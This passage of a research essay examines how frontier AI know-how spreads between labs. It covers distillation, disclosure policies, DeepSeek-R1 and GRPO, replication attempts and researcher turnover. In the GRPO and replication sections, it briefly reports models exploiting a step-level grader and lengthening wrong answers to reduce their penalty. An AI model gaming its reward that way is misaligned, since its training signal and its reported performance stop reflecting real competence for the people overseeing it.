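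Compute and engineering were serious obstacles. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, far more compute than most research groups could buy. At two bytes each, its weights alone fill 350 gigabytes, over four times the memory of the best AI chip of 2022, so a team had to learn to split the model across many chips without the run failing. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3, got as far as a model with 20 billion weights.

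*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, released in 2023. They took only about four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with DeepSeek-R1. By then the engineering was widely known and the followers had more chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used nearly 10²⁵ FLOP for V4 Pro, about 30 times the compute used for GPT-3.

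It is unclear whether the lag has changed since then. *How far behind are open models* reports that it has grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. AISI reports that the lag in hacking has shrunk, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's earlier average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and a change from three months to four is small given how much the estimate depends on the matching rule.

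Other industries provide a baseline. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms about how fast their technology reached competitors. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Those are times for information to arrive, and a rival still has to build something with it. An earlier study by Mansfield and his colleagues covered that step for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that legal imitation took, on average, about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. The times varied widely, and for about half of the products the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more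 than all of it. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

AI followers release a matching product in less time than Mansfield's firms took to learn how a rival's product worked. The comparison is loose, since an AI developer can match a score without knowing the leader's method, whereas Mansfield asked about knowledge of the method. The lag also depends on what one measures. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracks how long firms took to cite each other's work and reports typical lags of 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology.

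### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways such labs might stay close to the leaders: doing better research, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders.

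Ho doubts that better research is the answer. A shortage of chips pushes companies to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But labs use most of their compute for experiments, so the leaders, which have more of it, can test more ideas. They also pay junior researchers more, with salaries of around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

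Rivals do copy new capabilities, and they can do so with very little information. Within seven months after Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, AlphaFold 2, first appeared, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Ho estimates that it used about half the compute.

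Copying gives a follower only limited help. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders made further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. The leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

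Ho finds distillation the most convincing of the three. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, distillation reduced pretraining compute several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Savings across a broad range of abilities are smaller. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, and distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. Very small distilled models also perform much worse than the original. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

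Followers gain from waiting as well, because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. If it falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model after about 15 months. If distillation also cuts the compute needed to a third, the wait drops to about eight months. If compute needs fall twentyfold a year, as MIRI expects with distillation included, the wait is about nine months.

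Eight or nine months is close to the lag on private benchmarks, so ordinary progress and training on the leaders' outputs could explain most of the measured catch-up without any leaked methods. The calculation can't rule out leaks, because the yearly rates come from what followers achieved, and some of that may have depended on leaked know-how.

### Telling a leak from a rediscovery

An investigator could not tell whether a rival's capability came from a leaked method, an independent discovery or a cheaper training run without evidence of how the rival developed it.

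| Evidence | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs release similar models within days | Parallel work, since a training run alone can take months | Know-how may have leaked before either release, or one lab may have held its model back |
| The rival's model has the same odd phrases or mistakes | Training on the leader's outputs | Both models may have learned them from the same web text |
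| The two designs share an arbitrary setting or a bug | Copied code or documents | Both labs may have used the same public software |
| The rival has dated records of failed attempts that led up to the method | Independent discovery | A tip may have started the search |
| The rival gets a difficult method right at the first try, soon after hiring from the leader | Know-how that came with the new employee | The employee may have brought general skill and no secrets |
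| Many unconnected developers catch up at about the same time | Published ideas or falling costs | They may all have learned from one leak |
| The rival used as much compute as the leader, with a known method | More chips | Outside estimates of compute are often wrong |

When two labs' models share a design choice, the match is the strongest evidence against independent discovery if the choice is arbitrary. Any competent team might decide to use a mixture-of-experts design, so it means little that two labs both use one. If both had set an obscure constant to the same strange value, coincidence would be much less likely. Outsiders can check for such matches in open-weight models, whose designs are visible, but a closed lab's settings usually become public only through a lawsuit or a leak.

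Shared quirks are easier to study because anyone can collect a model's answers. Analysts count which words and phrases each model overuses and arrange the models in a family tree by similarity. Ho mentions one such tree that seems to show DeepSeek switching from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. He isn't sure how much weight to give it, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data. Shared phrases are at best evidence about training data, not about whether one lab knows how the other trains.

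The evidence is better for RoseTTAFold. Its paper and DeepMind's full description of AlphaFold 2 appeared on the same day, 15 July 2021, so the academics who built RoseTTAFold could not have taken the detailed architecture or training procedure from DeepMind's paper. They knew some of AlphaFold 2's design in advance, such as its use of attention and the type of module that builds the protein's structure, but this was already public. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate than AlphaFold 2, which is consistent with the academics having to work out the missing parts themselves.

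There is seldom a clear record of how quickly rivals reproduce a frontier language model's capabilities. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. If that is true, it could be because Anthropic was already close and needed only to learn that the approach worked, or because someone told its researchers more than OpenAI had announced.

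## What do research papers and product announcements give away?

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 that a language model trained to reason at length does much better at mathematics, though the announcement contained no method they could copy. Disclosures differ a lot in how much work they save rivals. A lab may show only that something works, explain roughly how, publish the full method, or release code or weights.

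| What the lab discloses | Example | Work it saves a rival | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| That something works | OpenAI showed GPT-4 answering questions about images in 2023 without explaining how | Finding out whether the goal is reachable | Finding a method |
| Roughly how | OpenAI's o1 announcement, 2024 | Testing other broad approaches | Designing the training and keeping it stable |
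| The full recipe | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Most of the search for a method | Data, software, tuning and the training run |
| Code | Google's transformer code, 2017 | Much of the engineering | Data, compute and adapting the code |
| Weights | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | The training run itself | Learning how to make the next model |

Even a rough hint can save a lab months of work. Suppose a lab has five promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. It would take six months on average to find the right one by testing them in random order, but only two months if the lab knew which to try first.

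A lab can release weights without explaining how it made them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by the team behind the transparency index, describes three of the most influential open-weight developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) as quite opaque. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4.

### From the transformer to GPT-4

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Other labs were similarly open. In June 2017, eight Google researchers published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They gave the number of layers, the training data and the schedule for adjusting the weights, and Google released code. Their largest model took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so a university group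 could repeat the work. A year later, OpenAI used the architecture for its first GPT model.

Also in June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train a system from people's preferences. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two clips looked more like one. OpenAI then applied the idea to language in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT in March 2022. That paper gave a nearly complete recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It described how about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, and how many prompts each stage used: roughly 13,000 for example answers, 33,000 for the model that predicts human preferences, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way, eight months later.

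Published results can also mislead. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, training text and compute grow. A lab could use them to plan a large run from small experiments. The researchers recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected both figures to about 3.2. For two years, anyone who followed the published rule made their models too large. If OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the better rule, as Buck reports, outsiders who relied on the literature were at a disadvantage without knowing it.

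By then OpenAI was already sharing less. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller, weaker version. From GPT-3 in 2020 it kept the weights to itself, though it still published GPT-3's architecture and size. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google's report on PaLM 2 two months later also left out the model's size and architectural details, which Google had published for the first PaLM in 2022.

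Even the GPT-4 report gave rivals some useful information. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next word and then refined with human feedback. It also reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Another lab could conclude that familiar methods still worked at that scale, and that small experiments were reliable enough to justify a very expensive run.

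### How much do labs publish now?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, Google DeepMind published 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. The researchers also found some evidence of a general decline in publishing between 2023 and 2024, which was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. Competition could explain this, but so could DeepMind's new work on Google's Gemini models, which left its researchers less time for papers.

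The number of papers a lab publishes is a poor measure of how much know-how it gives away, since a single paper can matter as much as the one that introduced the transformer. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations, compared with 22 for papers from six leading American universities. OpenAI's average is too low because the database had no citation data for InstructGPT, which would have added about 13,000 to the lab's total of 17,709.

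A July 2026 preprint covered 317 private AI companies, each worth over $1 billion. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 52% of the companies had never led a paper. OpenAI received 39% of all citations in the sample, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. The researchers couldn't see work that companies circulated only internally, and the sample excludes Google because it belongs to a listed company.

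Disclosure about individual models is a more direct measure. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The counts may change, because the database keeps adding models and the chapter's web edition already lists more American and Chinese models for 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their most compute-intensive models, though outsiders can still estimate the training compute.

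AI research as a whole has grown while the labs have become more secretive. Five leading AI conferences accepted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). If a lab keeps a method secret, many more outside researchers might now find and publish it than in 2014.

The best-documented change of policy is Google DeepMind's. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved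 publication. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

A six-month embargo is about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, half a year of progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.4. An embargo on Google's papers delays only part of that progress, but it lets the company use a method in one generation of products before competitors can read about it.

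DeepMind's priorities seem to have shifted further since then. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had changed jobs within the company over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. This is not direct evidence about publication rules, but scientists who move from open-ended research to products will probably have less to publish.

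Even after a paper has been reviewed, researchers may reveal secrets when they present it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference presentations among the occasions when employees may inadvertently give away sensitive information. A speaker who left a crucial setting out of the paper may still mention it if an audience member asks.

### What OpenAI showed of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and explained the method in a few sentences. Large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. The compute axes had no numbers, so rivals could see that more compute would help but not how much they would need.

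A competitor could also guess from the test results that OpenAI had trained o1 mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. In biology the score rose only from 62% to 69%, and human judges didn't prefer o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, on some writing tasks.

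OpenAI also published o1-preview's raw reasoning for several problems, so readers could see the model try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. For everything else, users got only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it hid the rest because of user experience, competitive advantage, and the possibility of monitoring the model's unaltered reasoning. Hiding the text also prevented rivals from collecting it in bulk and training on it.

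Some hints pointed to methods that rivals turned out not to need. o1's AIME score rose to 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000 attempts at each problem. OpenAI used a similar function to choose programs in an informatics contest, which helped raise the score from 156 points to 213. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI published in 2023, had also found that a grader trained to judge every step of a solution picked correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers. Outsiders therefore had some reason to think o1 depended on an elaborate system of graders or a search through many lines of reasoning.

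The software developer Simon Willison interpreted o1 more simply. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he described it as a specialised extension of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick that researchers had published in May 2022. Even in December 2024, OpenAI's updated system card (a safety document for the model) described the training only as large-scale reinforcement learning to reason with a chain of thought (OpenAI, 2024).

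### What DeepSeek had to find

DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1 with its weights and a paper. It had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published *DeepSeekMath*, which described a cheap way to do reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It also had a strong pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3. (Whether it had help from OpenAI's outputs is disputed.)

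OpenAI's announcement had left open how to score the model's reasoning and how complicated the training had to be. DeepSeek found that the training could be very simple. It started with V3 before any post-training, gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek didn't show it examples of good reasoning or grade the individual steps. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, close to the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1.

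R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added several stages to make R1. It first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then fine-tuned V3 again, this time on the combined set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

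DeepSeek's paper gave other developers a working sequence of training stages and a simple way to assign rewards. It also describes two failures. DeepSeek had tried to grade each reasoning step, but steps were hard to define, and the model learned to exploit the grader. It had also tried tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution, but found that language offers too many of them. Labs usually keep such failures secret, and these two involved methods that OpenAI's earlier work had made look promising.

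Within days after DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which also worked without tree search or step-by-step grading. That was too soon for Moonshot to have copied the approach from DeepSeek's paper. The two companies may have had other sources in common, but the coincidence suggests that a rough hint from OpenAI was enough for several competent teams to work out the rest within months.

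### GRPO, a method short enough to memorise

The reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek described in 2024 and used for R1 is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has five steps:

1. Take a problem with an answer that a computer can check.
2. Have the model write several answers to it.
3. Score each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
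5. Adjust the weights so that the text in answers with a positive advantage becomes likelier and the text in the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

The formula for the fourth step is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage would be about +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer of the answers are correct.

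The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually needs a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. That network is often as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation when the model has 671 billion weights, as V3 does. GRPO gets the same kind of estimate from the group's average score.

Under the formula, every advantage is zero on a task that the model always or never solves, so the task is no use for training. With 16 answers per problem, each with a 2% chance of being right, only about 28% of the groups will contain a correct answer, and the computation for the rest is wasted.

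GRPO, like the Chinchilla rule, is short enough to pass on in conversation, and an engineer could write the core of it in an afternoon. But DeepSeek had published GRPO long before R1, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. R1 showed that the method could produce a frontier reasoning model if the base model was strong enough and the training went on long enough.

### Why a published recipe isn't enough

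DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or training code. A week after the paper appeared, the AI company Hugging Face started an open project to rebuild both. A group at Berkeley replicated the method at a very small scale for less than $30, using reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion weights a number puzzle. Their model with half a billion weights didn't learn to reason its way to solutions, so a team that had tried only that size might have concluded that the method didn't work.

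Larger replication attempts had trouble. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, one of the best-documented replications. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model, to 47% on AIME. The team applied GRPO to the same model and got 30%, then changed the training in five ways, one after another.

| Training method | AIME score |
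|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit before they were finished | 36% |
| Also let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% |
| Also penalise answers gradually as they approach the length limit | 41% |
| Also give every word the same weight, whether the answer is long or short | 42% |
| Also replace problems that the model always solves or never solves | 50% |

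None of these changes is a deep idea. The second, for example, loosens the limit on how much one update can raise a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the model hardly ever tries unusual words. The team raised the limit to 28%. They had to experiment to find which of many such details mattered, and the ones that did added 20 percentage points in total.

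The team's final model beat DeepSeek's figure in half the training steps. But the experiment doesn't prove that DeepSeek used the same five tricks and left them out of its paper. DeepSeek hadn't released its training problems, so the team used different ones, and some of the original gap may have come from the difference in data.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a March 2025 paper from researchers in Singapore, identified a flaw in the published method itself. GRPO averaged its adjustments over the length of each answer, so every word in a long wrong answer got a smaller penalty than a word in a short one. The model could reduce the penalty by making its wrong answers longer. This error may explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which some people had taken as a sign of deeper thought. The researchers also found that Qwen's base models could already solve many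 mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, so success with Qwen doesn't guarantee success with another base model.

Even a short formula leaves some details unspecified. Statisticians calculate the standard deviation in two ways, dividing by the number of values or by one less. PyTorch, the software most labs use, divides by one less by default, which changes the advantages in the first example from ±1 to ±0.87. Here the difference is harmless because it shrinks every adjustment by the same factor. But a training system involves hundreds of such choices, and a paper rarely lists them all.

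In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature*, which included some of the settings missing from the original. DeepSeek reported that it had sampled 16 answers per problem and that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000. It had also set R1's limit on changes in probability to 10, rather than the usual value of around 0.2, and wrote that this choice was crucial. Anyone who worked from the original paper would probably have started with the usual value. A lab can easily leave a single number like this out of a paper, but a former employee could easily remember it.

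### Methods from open-weight developers

Since R1, companies that release weights have also kept publishing their methods in technical reports. They and the closed labs now regularly get ideas from these reports, which the closed labs can read without sharing anything in return.

Published work on Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, let AI companies start from tests that others had paid for. The researcher Keller Jordan published the procedure in late 2024 after testing it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot reported that it also worked on larger ones and needed about half the compute of the standard procedure. Runs with very large models could still become unstable, so Moonshot developed a correction and described it in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 that summer, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in April 2026.

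Methods for running models have spread in the same way. When a language model writes a new word, it normally compares it with all the earlier text, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. In September 2025 DeepSeek described a sparse attention method, in which a small component that needs little computation first selects about 2,000 earlier words or word fragments, and the model uses only those. Z.ai used the method in GLM-5 less than five months later. DeepSeek's V4 report went further, describing ways to compress the earlier text so that the model could handle about a million words and word fragments with a manageable amount of computation.

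These cases show that a competitor can put a published method into its product within months. They don't reveal what the closed labs know, and a closed lab may have found the same methods earlier or have better ones.

The open developers' reports are much less informative about data. According to Stanford HAI, IBM was the only one of 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that the index doesn't cover, releases the data, code and weights of its Olmo models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Anyone can examine how the institute did that, but readers of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's reports would have to assemble most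 of the data themselves.

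## How much know-how moves when researchers change labs?

People who train frontier models often change employers. They know much of what the papers leave out, such as DeepSeek's unusual limit on probability changes. They also know which data to buy and which experiments to skip.

### What a leaver may take

Employees may generally take their skill and experience to a new job. An engineer who can recognise the early signs of a failing training run can use that skill anywhere, and so can a researcher with a good sense of which ideas tend to fail. Employees may not take documents or code, or use the old employer's specific secrets, such as an unpublished setting. Knowledge of failures can count as experience if it is a general impression, such as that step-by-step grading causes trouble, but a remembered table of forty failed runs and their settings looks much more like a secret.

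American law generally treats using a secret from memory like copying it, but memory leaves far less evidence. A company can log who downloads a file but not what people remember, and they may not know themselves where an idea came from. Suppose a former DeepSeek engineer suggests that her new team at a rival lab try a much higher limit on probability changes. She might be repeating a secret, or she might have reasoned that the usual limit was too strict. The rival's records would show only that the team tried several values and one worked. She can also give something away by keeping quiet, since colleagues will notice if she refuses to spend time on tree search.

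### How many people move

The best recent data come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's figures from August 2026. The most useful source on retention by lab is still the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, an American venture-capital firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles.

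| Company | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in these jobs since 2022 | Staff still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |

The retention figures cover 2023–2024 and all kinds of staff, and Meta's covers the whole company. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) doesn't update them, but it reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies.

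A fast-growing lab can lose many people even if it hires several for each one who leaves. If OpenAI's staff grew by 97% in 2025 and it hired 5.7 people for each departure, about 21 people left for every 100 it had at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 7 for Anthropic. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. But OpenAI's two-year retention of 67% also implies that about 18% of staff left each year, so the two sources roughly agree.

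Many people who leave a lab go straight to a competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. In 2023–2024, according to SignalFire, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic therefore had far more chances to learn from these two rivals than they had to learn from it.

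Even modest turnover makes a widely known secret hard to keep. DeepMind's two-year retention implies that about 12% of staff leave each year. If 60% of them join one of those three rivals, an employee has about a 7% chance of doing so within a year. If five people know a secret and decide independently whether to move, the chance that at least one joins a rival within a year is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. With 20 people, it is 77%. However, a person who moves may not reveal the secret, and labs try hardest to retain the people who know the most.

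Other data suggest that movement is less concentrated. Yu, writing for a recruitment company, reports that people who left OpenAI went to more than 150 organisations, and that only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab took more than 15 each. Those counts come from a sample of 1,300 LinkedIn profiles, so the true numbers are probably higher. In November 2023, 702 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman. Sherwood News reported that only 41 of them, about 6%, had left ten months later.

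Researchers can also pass on what they know without changing labs. Buck says researchers at frontier labs occasionally tell him things that seem like leaks of important proprietary information, and that he often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another. Each move also puts former colleagues, and perhaps friends, at different labs.

### Founders and whole teams

Counting departures can mislead, because some researchers know far more than others. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and was helping to lead work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to start a company called Discovery Loop. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's losses coincided with its stricter publication rules.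 Those rules may have kept some methods out of print but, if they put researchers off, also encouraged people who knew those methods to leave.

Know-how can also return to the lab it came from, along with whatever researchers learned while they were away. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. Three members of its founding team went back to OpenAI together in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Lilian Weng later became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI too, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

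Large companies sometimes hire a start-up's key people without buying the company, an arrangement known as a reverse acquihire. In August 2024, Google hired Shazeer and some of the research team from Character.AI, a chatbot company he had co-founded, and licensed the start-up's technology, for a reported total of $2.7 billion. The licence let the new employees use Character.AI's methods openly at Google, without having to separate their own skills from the start-up's secrets. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later, an ordinary job change that comes with no such licence.

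*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of the network of people in frontier AI, traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain, an earlier Google research group. This network shows who could have carried a method from one lab to another, but finding out whether anyone did requires looking at what labs built after hiring from rivals.

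### What did the newcomers build?

Anthropic is the best-known example of a lab started by a rival's staff. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. According to a forum comment by Lempel, they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, also joined. By December 2021, five months before Meta released its GPT-3 equivalent, Anthropic was publishing research on its own language models with up to 52 billion weights.

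The founders' experience must have helped, but a company without it built a similar model. In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose founders hadn't developed GPT-3, launched a model with 178 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. OpenAI's published description, competent engineers and enough money were evidently sufficient to build a model of that size. OpenAI lost some skilled people and gained a competitor that knew most of its methods as of 2020, but it kept the know-how itself and went on to publish InstructGPT and launch ChatGPT within two years.

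Elon Musk's xAI announced its twelve-person founding team in July 2023, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Four months later it released its first model, Grok-1. By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. An experienced team needed only months to reach the level of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's original model, which was about a year old. But xAI didn't get close to the best models until Grok 3 in February 2025, after it had built a data centre with at least 100,000 AI chips. Its founders' know-how seems to have saved it time at the start, but it then needed a lot of compute to catch up with the leaders.

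Meta is a better test, because it already had plenty of chips and an AI laboratory. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026). That summer Meta created a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for it, recruiting heavily from rivals. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after it was created.

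The testing company Artificial Analysis periodically revises its Intelligence Index, so only scores on the same version are comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 on the version used in April 2026, behind only three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The website llmx-tech lists a score of 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

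| Scores published in | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | Muse Spark 1.3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 18 | 52 | – | – | – |
| July and August 2026 | – | 43 | 51 | 54 | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | 53 | 57 | 61 |

Llama 4's score of 18 and the September score of 61 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. On a single scale, Meta still improved quickly. Its best model trailed the leading one by 17 points just before the July release (43 against 60) and by 7 points in August (54 against 61).

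It is harder to say how much of this came from what the new staff knew. Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model and Muse Spark is, so part of the jump from 18 to 52 came from an approach that DeepSeek had published before Llama 4 came out. llmx-tech reports that Meta also claims its new methods reach Maverick's capability with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, the company did more than add chips. But Ho and MIRI estimate that compute efficiency across the field improves about sixfold to twentyfold a year. A tenfold gain in a year would mean that Meta, after falling behind, improved about as fast as everyone else. Its recruits could have achieved that with skill and public knowledge.

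Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the August scale, above Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, although Moonshot had less compute and hadn't hired dozens of people from American labs. Moonshot may have had other help, such as training on the leaders' outputs, but it evidently didn't need a hiring spree to reach that level. Meta's case is decent evidence that a new team can rescue a well-funded lab within a year, but it only weakly suggests that the team brought secrets, because Meta changed its managers, budget, software and staff all at once.

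High pay doesn't show that labs are buying secrets either, since a researcher's skill alone could justify it. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* quotes a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2016. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. The same essay says that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, an average of $95 billion each. A researcher whose skill made one company's spending 0.1% more productive would be worth $95 million a year to it, more than Meta offered.

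### What economists have measured

Economists have studied larger numbers of moves, mostly in other industries and mostly through patents. A patent cites earlier patents that the invention builds on, so a citation can be evidence that knowledge passed from one firm to another.

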